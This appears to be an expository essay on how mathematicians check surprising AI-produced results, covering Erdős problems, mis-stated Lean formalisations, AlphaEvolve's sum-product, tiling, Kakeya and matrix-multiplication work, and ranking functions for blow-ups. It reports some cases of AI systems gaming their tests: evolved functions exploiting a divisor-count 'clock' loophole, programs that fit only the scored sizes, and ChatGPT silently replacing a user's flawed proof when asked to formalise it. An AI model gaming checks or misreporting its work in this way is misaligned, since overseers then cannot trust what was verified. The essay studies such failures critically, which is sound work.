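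For exponents p between 1 and 2, Tang gave the constant ((n − 2)/n)^(p/2), but the inequality is false with that constant. The roots 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 are a counterexample at p = 1.5. The sum of |z|^p is 3 + 3^1.5 ≈ 8.196 over the critical points and 4 + 4^1.5 = 12 over the roots. The ratio is about 0.6830, which exceeds the constant, 0.6^0.75 ≈ 0.6817. Tang used interpolation, which derives a bound for one exponent from bounds for a smaller and a larger one. Interpolation is valid for arbitrary lists of numbers but can fail when the lists have to sum to zero.

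In the joint paper, the bound for all p ≥ 2 had become a conjecture, with a proof for fourth powers. Zhang proved the full conjecture in November 2026, and also proved that a smaller constant holds and is sharp for odd degrees from 5 upwards. ChatGPT 6.0 suggested the approach to the odd-degree proof. For p > 2, the only polynomials that attain the odd-degree constant have two distinct roots, with multiplicities as equal as possible. For degree 5, these are multiples and rescalings of the polynomial with roots 3, 3, −2, −2, −2.

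This is close to the best outcome such a surprise can have, because the search exposed a mistake in the researchers' reasoning, the polynomials were simple enough to explain the mistake, and the explanation led to new theorems.

### Erdős problem 124

The statement of the de Bruin–Sharma problem was sound, but the expected answer was wrong. For problem 124 in Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős problems, the doubt was about the statement.

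Take some whole numbers, all at least 3, as bases d_1, …, d_r, and suppose that

1/(d_1 − 1) + … + 1/(d_r − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers, starting with 1, form three lists: 1, 3, 9, 27, …; 1, 4, 16, …; and 1, 7, 49, …. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with no entry used twice.

In late November 2025, Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from Harmonic, proved in Lean that the answer is yes. The result follows from an older fact, Brown's criterion, which applies to all the entries sorted from smallest to largest. If the first entry is 1, and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of distinct entries.

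To see that the lists satisfy the criterion, let x be any entry after the first. For a base d, the powers of d that come before x are 1, d, d² and so on up to some point. If d^e is the first power that hasn't yet appeared, then d^e is at least x, and the powers before it add up to

(d^e − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1. So x is at most one more than the sum of all the terms before it, which is what the criterion requires.

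The harder version comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. For any chosen k ≥ 1, it allows only d^k and higher powers of each base d, and the bases must have no common factor. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and k = 1, the entries are 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The proof above fails because the first entry is no longer 1. The numbers 1, 2, 5 and 6 cannot be produced, and the problem is to show that such gaps eventually stop for every permitted choice of bases and k. The condition on common factors also matters now, since bases that were all multiples of 3 could only produce multiples of 3. The easy proof never used that condition. When a proof does not use a hypothesis that specialists considered necessary, it may prove a different statement from the one they intended.

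Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed until Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on it. Alexeev believed the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly strengthened form of the conjecture on Bloom's site.

Mathematicians worked out in public how significant the proof was, partly in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion that Anh Nguyễn started on the Lean community's forum. Before anyone got excited, Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who cared about Erdős problems to confirm that the Lean statement said what Erdős meant, and someone to check whether the literature already contained a solution. Bloom then concluded that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this version of the question in two fairly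 obscure problem collections from 1997. But he judged this version about as hard as a competition problem, and its solution appeared to have no bearing on the 1996 version.

Bloom couldn't tell which version Erdős intended in 1997. Erdős may have meant the hard one and written it down wrongly. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its four authors had missed it. If so, the easy version was a genuine question, and Aristotle answered it.

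### Erdős problem 728

Participants had to work out what problem 728 meant before they could judge an answer. The problem is about how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. If a equals n, the two expressions are identical and the gap equals b, which can be arbitrarily large, so any version worth solving has to exclude this case.

Kevin Barreto produced a proof for Erdős Problem #728 with AI systems in January 2026. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) describes the original statement as ambiguous, and lists the result as an affirmative answer to a stronger version that people took to be the intended question. Participants in the problem's online forum had therefore helped settle the statement as well as the proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) also records Tao's observation that the argument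 proves more than the written result, since it works for gaps up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of log n.

That last observation is reassuring because a proof that depends on a quirk of the wording usually fails when somebody strengthens the statement, and this one still worked.

### How often a surprise was an insight

The best count comes from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which addressed 13 Erdős problems. The team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then marked open in Bloom's database. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

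| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct for some reading of the problem, but not the intended one | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) answered the wrong question. Only five seemed new, and some of those solved just one part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself, but they considered one, on problem 1051, to be of mild wider interest. Mathematicians and AI systems later worked together to extend it into a paper.

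These figures are a discouraging prior for anyone who receives a valid but surprising answer to an old problem, though they probably exaggerate how often the problem statements were faulty. Most of the misreadings came from ambiguous terms. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the team hadn't given Aletheia those explanations, so it often chose a legitimate but unintended meaning. "Completeness", for example, has a strong and a weak sense. An agent with the site's definitions would presumably have made fewer of these mistakes. The rest came from transcription errors or omissions on the website or in Erdős's own papers.

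The hardest case was problem 75. Aletheia had found a correct solution to a non-trivial problem, and the website had copied the statement accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős's own formulation was flawed and that he had meant something else. Comparing the website with the paper could not have revealed this, so the check required people who knew the subject well enough to recognise what the question should have been.

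Feng and colleagues found the last stage of their work the longest and most laborious. By then they knew the proofs were correct and were trying to determine whether each one addressed the intended problem and whether the answer was already in the literature.

### Wrong statements in Lean

Even with a formal proof, somebody still has to read the statement, and a formal statement can be wrong in ways that an informal one can't.

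In Lean, for example, dividing one natural number by another discards the remainder, so 1/5 is 0. Suppose somebody formalises the inequality that de Bruin and Sharma conjectured and lets Lean compute (n − 4)/n and 2/n² as natural numbers. Both are 0 for every n from 4 upwards. The formal statement then implies that the fourth powers of the critical points add up to at most 0, so every critical point must be zero. The polynomial with roots 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 is a counterexample. A theorem prover would return a valid, machine-checked disproof of the formal statement, even though mathematicians have proved the conjecture itself.

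Testing the statement on a few known examples would expose this mistake. For the roots 1, 1, −1, −1, the critical points are 1, 0 and −1, and both sides of the correct inequality equal 2. If the formal version gives 2 ≤ 0, it is wrong. It also helps to have the prover attempt both a proof and a disproof, and to be suspicious if either succeeds much faster than expected for a problem considered that hard.

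In the discussion of problem 124, Buzzard noted that the formal statement Google DeepMind had published seemed to have some issue. In the same discussion, Joseph Myers made the more general point that a literal statement can be much easier to prove or disprove than intended, and that people can then reformulate it to keep the idea while blocking the easy argument.

A more recent dispute concerns statements inside a proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper, which proves that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, with the accompanying Lean version. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. A second estimate has a different bound and a different proof in Lean.

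These mismatches don't cast doubt on the final theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes it. They also don't claim that the printed proof is wrong. But the Lean check doesn't support the lemma with m + 4 derivatives, so if another mathematician wants to reuse that version, somebody has to verify the printed argument in the ordinary way.

They show how this can happen with a much smaller example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A user gave ChatGPT a false proof of this, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the user's proof was wrong. The theorem was true in both versions, so checking only the statement would not have revealed the error.

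Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguity in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no program can always perform. No automatic translator can therefore be perfect on every text. The result has little bearing on any particular statement, which a specialist can often read and check in a few minutes.

### Literal and intended readings

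Mathematicians disagree about whether a valid answer to a statement as written should count as a solution. There is a good case that it should, because intentions are private and often lost, and the statement is public and fixed. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him what he meant by the problem that appeared in the 1997 collections. If people could reject any answer by saying they had meant something else, no problem would ever be safely solved. Bloom partly follows this reasoning in his verdict on problem 124, where he accepts the proof as an answer to something Erdős asked.

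Applying the rule strictly would count the 50 misread problems as solved, and Aletheia would have solved or located solutions to 63 open problems instead of 13. Feng and colleagues called those 50 answers "technically valid but mathematically meaningless" and counted only the answers to the intended questions.

But their standard depends on evidence about what people intended, and an easy solution is not enough to show that they intended a different question. If it were, no Erdős problem could ever turn out to be easy, and some evidently are. Feng and colleagues describe some of their five new solutions as no harder than exercises for graduate students, and they still counted them.

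The evidence has to come from something other than the difficulty of the solution. For problem 124, it comes from the 1996 paper, which states the harder version in full. It is therefore sensible to record that Aristotle solved the 1997 version and that its proof does not address the 1996 version. Both sides can accept this without conceding anything. For problem 75, the evidence was the judgement of specialists, which is weaker but still independent of how Aletheia's proof worked.

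The difference between the intended question and the expected answer also matters. Georgiev and colleagues were right to require that the roots sum to zero, because that condition was part of the question. The values 0.6 and 0.28 were only expected answers. If the team had treated them as part of the problem, they would have kept adjusting the search until they gave up and recorded a correct result as a failure.

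An answer that exploits the wording can still be useful if somebody repairs the statement. Feng and colleagues planned to propose revised versions of the problems that Aletheia had answered in an unintended sense. In the forum discussion, Myers suggested running AI provers on an entire public collection of formalised conjectures and reporting the successes, the failures and the faulty statements they expose. Myers also suggested repeating this as the systems improve and the collection grows.

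## When results at tested sizes do not settle the general question

Even when the problem statement is right and the scorer is exact, results at the tested sizes may not carry over to other sizes. The tested sizes may be too small to show the long-run trend, or they may share a property that other sizes lack.

### Sums and products modulo a prime

For a finite set A, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members and A·A the set of all products, where a member may pair with itself. The numbers from 1 to 10 have 19 different sums and 42 different products. The powers of 2 from 1 to 512 have only 19 products, but they have 55 sums, the most that ten numbers can have. Erdős and Szemerédi conjectured that at least one of the two counts is always large. For any ε > 0, the larger count should be at least N^(2 − ε) for every set of N members, once N is big enough. The numbers from 1 to n fit this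 pattern even though their multiplication table contains many repeats. Computational Complexity's *Humans Solve Erdos Problem!!* (2026) explains that products of two primes alone give at least on the order of n²/(log n)² different values.

Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a version of the problem in which all arithmetic is modulo a prime p and A has N members, where N is √p rounded down. Mathematicians had already proved that the best achievable value of the larger count lies between roughly N^(5/4) and N^(3/2).

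The upper figure comes from intersecting a random arithmetic progression (equal steps) with a random geometric progression (equal ratios), each with p^(3/4) terms. Each contains one in p^(1/4) of the numbers modulo p, so they share about p^(1/2) = N numbers. Sums of two shared numbers lie in an arithmetic progression about twice as long as the original, and products lie in a geometric progression about twice as long, so there are at most about 2p^(3/4) = 2N^(3/2) of each.

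The scorer ran each program on several primes, computed log(larger count)/log N for each, and averaged the results. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the intersecting progressions. For primes near 10^9, where N is about 31,600, it also found sets whose larger count was slightly below N^(3/2). The counts are whole numbers, so rounding could not explain this.

A constant factor could bring the score below 1.5 without changing the exponent. If the larger count is c·N^(3/2), the score is 1.5 + log c/log N. With c = 0.9, that is 1.490 at N = 31,600 and 1.4995 at N = 10^100. A score slightly below 1.5 at one size is therefore weak evidence of a better exponent.

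### The construction from Gaussian integers

Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, analysed the winning program for the team. The program starts from Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. It keeps those whose norm, a² + b², is at most R² and has no prime factor above a threshold L. AlphaEvolve chose R = 3.2⌊√k⌋ + 5, and its greedy rule for L usually picked values such as 13 or 17.

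The program then replaces i with a whole number whose square is −1 modulo p. Such a number exists when p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. For p = 13, it can be 5, because 25 is −1 modulo 13. This turns 1 + i into 6 and 2 + i into 7. The product of 1 + i and 2 + i is 1 + 3i, which becomes 16, or 3 modulo 13, and 6 × 7 = 42 is also 3 modulo 13. Because the replacement preserves sums and products, it can't increase either count.

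The limit on the norm keeps the number of sums low, because two points in a disc of radius R add up to a point in a disc of radius 2R. For a target of N = 31,600 members, R ≈ 571. The larger disc holds about 4.1 million Gaussian integers, fewer than N^(3/2), which is about 5.6 million.

The limit on prime factors keeps the number of distinct products low. With L = 17, every member is a product of powers of the same ten Gaussian primes, times 1, −1, i or −i. Multiplying two members adds the exponents of those primes, so many pairs give the same product, as happens with powers of 2.

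### Why the authors judged the gain a small-size effect

Erdős and Szemerédi had used a similar idea for ordinary integers. Their sets consist of numbers with only small prime factors, and the larger count is at most N^(2 − c/log log N) for some constant c > 0. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve had independently found something analogous.

As N grows, the exponent in that formula climbs towards 2, which is worse than 3/2. It climbs slowly because log log N grows slowly. The table uses an illustrative value, c = 1.2, so that the exponent starts just below 1.5.

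| N | log log N | 2 − 1.2/log log N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31,600 | 2.34 | 1.487 |
| 10^6 | 2.63 | 1.543 |
| 10^100 | 5.44 | 1.779 |
| 10^10,000 | 10.04 | 1.881 |

With this c, the advantage over 3/2 is gone by N ≈ 61,000. Someone who tested only primes near 10^9 would see an improvement and no sign that it was about to disappear.

The four units also contributed. If multiplying by any unit leaves A unchanged, its N members form N/4 groups of four, and the number of products is at most about N²/8 instead of N²/2. This factor of four changes the score by 0.134 at N = 31,600 but by only 0.006 at N = 10^100.

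Larger tests would have helped only a little. Raising p a thousandfold, to 10^12, makes N a million and requires counting around a billion sums, yet log log N rises only from 2.34 to 2.63. The team reached its judgement by working out what the program did and recognising the family its sets belonged to. The sets remain valid examples for the primes where AlphaEvolve found them, but they don't support a lower exponent for all large primes.

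### Later counterexamples over the real numbers

The original conjecture has since turned out to be false for real numbers. In May 2026, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues constructed arbitrarily large sets in which both counts are at most N^(2 − c) for a fixed c > 0 (*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*). This raises the question of whether AlphaEvolve's small gain was an early sign that the conjecture was false.

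It had not, and their construction shows why. They work in number fields, which extend the fractions by a root of some polynomial. The degree d of the field is the degree of that polynomial, and the Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2. Each set A combines a box of algebraic integers (the field's counterpart of whole numbers) with a box of units. For some fixed constant C, it satisfies

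|A + A| ≤ C^d |A| and |A·A| ≤ 2^(−d) |A|².

If d stays fixed, 2^(−d) is a constant factor and, like the factor from the four units, stops mattering as N grows. Bloom and colleagues let d grow roughly in proportion to log N, which turns 2^(−d) into a power of N.

*The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (Lemley and Chew, 2026) proves that this method needs number fields of growing degree. For sets built this way in any fixed number field, the larger of the number of sums and the number of products is at least N^(2 − o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as N grows. The theorem also covers AlphaEvolve's sets before the reduction modulo p, provided L stays fixed. Those sets then have so few products that the number of sums must approach the maximum, N²/2. If L grows with N, the theorem no longer applies, and the Erdős–Szemerédi formula is the better guide.

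Bloom and colleagues also work modulo p and find sets with at most √p members and an exponent of 2 − c. Their c is tiny, so this exponent is not close to 3/2, and the known range for sets of about √p members is still 5/4 to 3/2. The conjecture for ordinary integers remains open, according to the table of bounds in *Sum-product exponent for the reals*. The 2026 results therefore do not change the judgement on AlphaEvolve's construction.

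An explicit version of the real-number proof gives c ≥ 0.00000087. At that rate, a set needs about 10^346,000 members before the saving reaches a factor of two. A day later, Ingo Althoefer used ChatGPT to raise the constant to 0.000719, which lowers that size to about 10^419. This saving persists however large the set gets, but no computer could detect it by counting, whereas AlphaEvolve's gain was visible at N = 31,600 and should vanish at larger sizes.

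### A correct disproof that its finder rejected

Other AI systems also disproved the real-number conjecture. An agent generated the proofs in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), and the human author checked them all. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic made an announcement about the real-number case in June 2026, and Anthropic hosts two documents on it. One, *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^(2−ε) sum–product bound over ℝ*, proves a saving of 10^−5 in the exponent, again with fields of growing degree.

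The other, *An unconditional chain, not asserted*, describes an AI solver that found such a construction but declined to claim it. The solver had commissioned an adversarial check of its argument, which found only two defects, a constant that was too small and a missing hypothesis. Both were easy to repair. The solver still judged the result "far more likely to indicate an undetected error than to be true", because experts believed the conjecture.

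The main doubt was whether a classical estimate controlled the number of units. The solver listed this as the first thing to verify, and it could be settled from the literature. The solver also proposed a numerical study in fields of moderate degree. Such a study could have tested the unit counts, but the saving of about 2 × 10^−5 in the exponent would have been too small to detect.

Georgiev and colleagues were right to distrust a gain seen only at particular sizes. The solver, however, had an argument that covered sets of every size, so the expert consensus was a good reason to check the doubtful step but not to believe there was an error that nobody could find.

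### A tiling program that worked for perfect squares

Tests can also mislead when the sizes are large enough but too similar. The sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. For an n by n grid, an easy arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles, but the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. At n = 2025, the easy arrangement uses 4,048 tiles and the minimum is 2,112.

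Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would work for every n, but scored it only on values of n that are perfect squares. The score was the number of tiles plus a penalty, which was infinite if tiles overlapped and otherwise measured how far each row and column was from having one uncovered square. They averaged normalised scores over small and large grids. In the prompt, they included pictures of what earlier programs had built for a few small values of n and encouraged AlphaEvolve to extend the pattern.

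AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all the perfect squares. When the team ran one of them on every whole number, it was optimal for some of the other numbers and inconsistent on the rest. The arrangement that works for perfect squares differs slightly from the one that works for every whole number, and the score did not reward the general version. Some of the successful programs built the right arrangement directly, while others reached it without any identifiable principle.

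Whether this counts as a failure depends on the claim. The program produces the arrangement that the Olympiad problem needs, because 2025 is a perfect square (45²). But it is wrong as an answer to the prompt, which asked for every n, and only 45 of the first 2,025 whole numbers are perfect squares.

### A perfect score on 71 singularities

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* describes a longer struggle with a test set. A singularity is a point where a shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. Blowing up the point replaces it with all the directions through it, which can separate crossing branches. Mathematicians repeat this until no singularities are left, and they need a proof that the process stops.

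A ranking function can prove that a process must end. It assigns each stage a value lower than the last, from a set such as the non-negative whole numbers, in which values cannot keep falling forever. In positive characteristic, where a prime number p counts as zero, nobody knows a suitable function for shapes of dimension four or more.

Bérczi built a simplified simulator of the process and used AlphaEvolve to evolve the ranking function. The function took 26 numerical features of the current stage and returned a list of numbers. Two lists are compared at the first entry where they differ. Because natural measures can rise temporarily in positive characteristic, the scorer checked only that the best value so far improved at least once every five steps.

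| Test set | Cases solved | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad mix of primes and dimensions | 14 | Bérczi restricted the problem to p = 3 and dimension 4 |
| 71 singularities, two-entry function | 71 | A five-entry version failed on a new singularity |
| 71 singularities, five whole-number entries | 71 | The function failed on a new singularity |
| 100 singularities, including the last failure | 100 | Bérczi conjectured that the function works more widely |

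The first perfect function merged several components into one weighted sum, with weights as large as 284,669,250. The weights were so unequal that they practically ranked the components by priority, so Bérczi asked whether the components would also work as separate entries. GPT-5.2 Pro found a singularity on which they didn't. The second entry dropped to zero at step 2 and then rose again. Since it could never go below zero, the best value did not improve for more than ten steps. Strictly, this refuted only the version with separate entries, not the function that had scored perfectly.

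The next failure did hit the scored function. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the singularity

z³ + x¹² + y⁶ + w⁹y⁴ + x⁹y⁸w¹⁰.

After five stages the best value was (3, 915, 522, 5000, 220), and none of the next five stages improved on it. One of them produced (3, 999, 511, 4770, 210). Its last three entries were better, but it ranked worse overall because its second entry, 999, is greater than 915.

The perfect score therefore meant that the 71 chosen cases were too easy. Bérczi watched for this problem throughout and added harder cases whenever a function passed too easily. The experiment also included plots of the values along a reference example and records of how often they rose and how long they stalled, which helped reveal weak tests and scoring defects.

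Some early functions had relied on a simpler loophole. The input features included the number of exceptional divisors (the pieces that blow-ups add) created so far. That number works as a clock, so a function based on it can keep falling without measuring the singularity. Bérczi limited the inputs to a description of the current stage and required identical inputs to give identical outputs. The limit on inputs matters more here, because a function based on the divisor count would still meet the second requirement if the count were one of its inputs.

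The score of 100 out of 100 needs the same caution as the earlier 71 out of 71. The counterexample was added to the test set and used to help select the new function, so it was no longer independent evidence. Bérczi states the general claim as a conjecture and stresses that only finite computation supports it.

### From a pattern to a proof for Kakeya sets

In one group of experiments, Georgiev and colleagues went beyond evidence from finitely many cases. They studied Kakeya sets, which are sets of points (x, y, z), with coordinates modulo a prime p, that contain a full line in every direction. The problem is to make such a set as small as possible. They ran AlphaEvolve on it in generalizer mode, over many large primes.

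For primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set that is simple enough to describe. Let S contain 0 and every non-zero square modulo p, and let g = (p − 1)/4. A point belongs to the set if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z are both in S
- x = 0 and y + z² is in S
- x = 0 and z = 0

A few lines of algebra show that this works for every such prime. A line in direction (1, a, b) consists of the points (t, at + c, bt + e). On this line, the two expressions in the first condition are

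t² + (a + b)t + (c + g + e) and t² + (a − b)t + (c + g − e).

We can choose c and e so that these equal (t + (a + b)/2)² and (t + (a − b)/2)², which are always in S. For the directions (0, a, 1), we complete the square in the same way and use the second condition. The third condition gives the line in direction (0, 1, 0).

The exact size takes more work. The team asked Deep Think for a formula with a proof, and it gave

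p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

The researchers then compared formulas like this with the sizes that AlphaEvolve's programs had produced for several primes. The case p = 5, where S = {0, 1, 4} and g = 1, is small enough to do by hand. There are 9 points for each of the four non-zero values of x and 17 for x = 0, giving a total of 53, which matches the formula.

This comparison is a useful test because a mistake in a long count will usually make the total wrong at some prime. It gave the team some confidence that a proof was right, but it could not rule out a failure at an untested prime. To be certain in one case, they used AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, to turn Deep Think's argument into a complete Lean proof. This was possible because the argument was long but elementary, and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything it needed.

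### Why people checked the four-dimensional proof

In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set whose size is at most

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^(3/2)),

where the last term stands for an error no larger than some constant times p^(3/2). Deep Think's proof connected the size to elliptic curves. The number of points on such a curve modulo p varies irregularly from prime to prime, by up to 2√p either side of p + 1, which explains why the formula contains an error term instead of a further polynomial term.

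This ruled out both automatic checks. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof as it stood in 2025. Without an exact formula, the team also couldn't check Deep Think's claim against the computed sizes. At p = 101, for example, a mistake of 1/16 in the coefficient of p² would change the predicted size by about 638, but p^(3/2) is about 1,015, so the error term could hide the mistake.

The formal step failed because of limits in the available tools, not a known fault in the construction, so Georgiev and colleagues checked the proof by hand. They did the same for a construction in five dimensions.

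### Choosing sizes and programs

The easiest precaution is to keep some sizes out of the search and run the finished program on them. These sizes should differ from the tested ones in kind as well as magnitude. A few sizes that were not perfect squares would have exposed the tiling program, but larger perfect squares would not have. The researchers who evolved bin-packing rules also tested them on longer lists, but the items in those lists had the same range of sizes.

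Held-out sizes lose their value as a test once somebody uses the results to revise the search. Bérczi's counterexample lost its value this way when it was added to the test set. A second claim of success needs new cases, preferably from a person or model that is trying to break the program.

Researchers can also control what information the search receives. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted programs that generalise, they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small values of n, and found that this helped. They suggest that less data encourages more fundamental ideas. In their function-guessing game, they showed AlphaEvolve the rough shape of the functions it had got wrong, but the exact coefficients changed between runs, so a program could not succeed by storing them.

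A scorer should combine results across sizes in a way that matches the claim. An average lets good results at some sizes offset a failure at another, but a claim about every n requires success at every size. Bérczi's last scorer gave two points for each solved case and deducted less than one point for each failure, so solving another case always raised the score more than failing less badly on one.

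When a score is an exponent, it also helps to check how the gain changes with size. If the gain comes from a constant factor, the score's gap below 1.5 shrinks in proportion to 1/log N, so it halves when N grows from 31,600 to a billion. A gap that stays the same is better evidence of a lower exponent, though a log log effect can look almost constant over a short range. Gains at small sizes are common. For example, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on a published construction of Nikodym sets, which are relatives of Kakeya sets, using heuristics that happened to suit small primes.

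When programs have similar scores, simpler ones are preferable because they have less room for rules that fit only particular test cases. A function with many adjustable constants can pass 71 tests without capturing any principle, and it gives a mathematician little to build a proof from. The three conditions for the Kakeya set were short enough to express algebraically for every suitable prime.

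## Whether a correct result is new and informative

A correct answer to the intended question may still add little to mathematics because somebody found it before, the gain is too small to matter, or nobody understands why it works. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Anyone can check the method by expanding its formulas, but people have disputed both its novelty and its importance.

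### What the 48 counts

The usual way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again for each multiplication of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

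These counts leave out additions and multiplications by fixed constants. That makes sense when the entries are large blocks, since multiplying two blocks takes much longer than adding them. When a computer applies a method repeatedly to blocks within blocks, the work for n by n matrices grows like n^2.8074 with Strassen's method and n^2.7925 with a 48-multiplication method. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the 48-multiplication method needs about 12% fewer multiplications.

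Google DeepMind (2025) announced the result as an improvement on Strassen's algorithm, which it called the previous best "in this setting", meaning complex matrices. Novikov and colleagues wrote that getting below 49 multiplications had been an open problem for 56 years in every field of characteristic 0, such as the rational, real and complex numbers.

### Earlier algorithms with 48 or fewer

*About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* (2025), a post on a forum for users of the Maple algebra software, objects that this wording is misleading. Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that takes 48 multiplications. It relies on the identity

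a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so a computer can calculate them once and reuse them. That takes 8 multiplications for A and 8 for B, and each of the 16 entries of the answer needs two more, so the total is 8 + 8 + 32 = 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 for number systems that allow division by 2, and Rosowski later removed the divisions.

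However, expanding the bracket gives b₂a₂ where the answer needs a₂b₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but usually differ for matrices, so Winograd's method doesn't work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Novikov and colleagues had written about the "rank" of an algorithm, a technical term that excludes methods like Winograd's, so their sentence was defensible on this point. But a reader who didn't know the term would have taken it to mean that nobody had multiplied 4 by 4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications.

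Igor Kaporin's method for complex matrices is a more serious problem for the claim. He published it in November 2024, six months before the AlphaEvolve announcement. According to *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026), it also takes 48 multiplications and works on blocks. So AlphaEvolve does not appear to have been the first to reach 48 for complex matrices.

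It did find a different algorithm. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W,

so a user can transform A and B, run an algorithm on the results and then undo the transformation. Building these steps into the algorithm changes its constants but not its number of multiplications. In June 2025 Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, found a transformation that removes every complex number from AlphaEvolve's algorithm and leaves only fractions. Moran and colleagues turned the search for such transformations into a systematic test, and proved that none of them makes Kaporin's algorithm real. If one of these transformations turned Kaporin's algorithm into AlphaEvolve's, Kaporin's would have a real version too.

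The answer to "what was the previous record?" therefore depends on the number system and on whether the method has to work on blocks.

| Number system | Multiplications | Method | Works on blocks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any in which ab = ba | 48 | Winograd, 1968 | No |
| Any in which ab = ba | 46 | Rosowski, improving on Waksman, 1970 | No |
| Any | 49 | Strassen's method used twice, 1969 | Yes |
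| Arithmetic modulo 2 | 47 | AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system | Yes |
| Complex numbers | 48 | Kaporin, 2024; AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Yes |
| Any that allows division by 2 | 48 | Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | Yes |

No transformation can remove the restriction in the last row, because Moran and colleagues also proved that AlphaEvolve's algorithm has no equivalent with whole-number constants. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of an online catalogue of records, lists 48 as the best known count and cites variants from 2026 that use fewer additions or lose less accuracy. When Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* surveyed the field in 2022, the minimum was unproved for this size and every other except 2 by 2, for which Winograd had proved that it is seven.

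### Ernest Davis's doubts

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) doubted that the matrix result had much practical or theoretical value, while stressing that he was no expert. He objected mainly to the method's use of complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for real matrices AlphaEvolve's method would need between 50 and 144 multiplications. The fraction-only version removed this objection within the month.

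His practical doubt has held up better. AlphaEvolve's method originally needed 1,264 additions, while using Strassen's method twice takes 318, or 132 once optimised. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives a version of AlphaEvolve's method with 284 additions, doublings and halvings, which is still 152 more operations than optimised Strassen to save one multiplication. If the entries are m×m blocks and a computer multiplies them in the ordinary way, the saved multiplication removes about 2m³ steps and the extra operations add 152m², so the method can't reduce the total unless the blocks are more than about 76 wide. Even this ignores the time spent moving data. According to the Maple post, the ordinary method is usually fastest because programmers have thoroughly optimised its use of memory.

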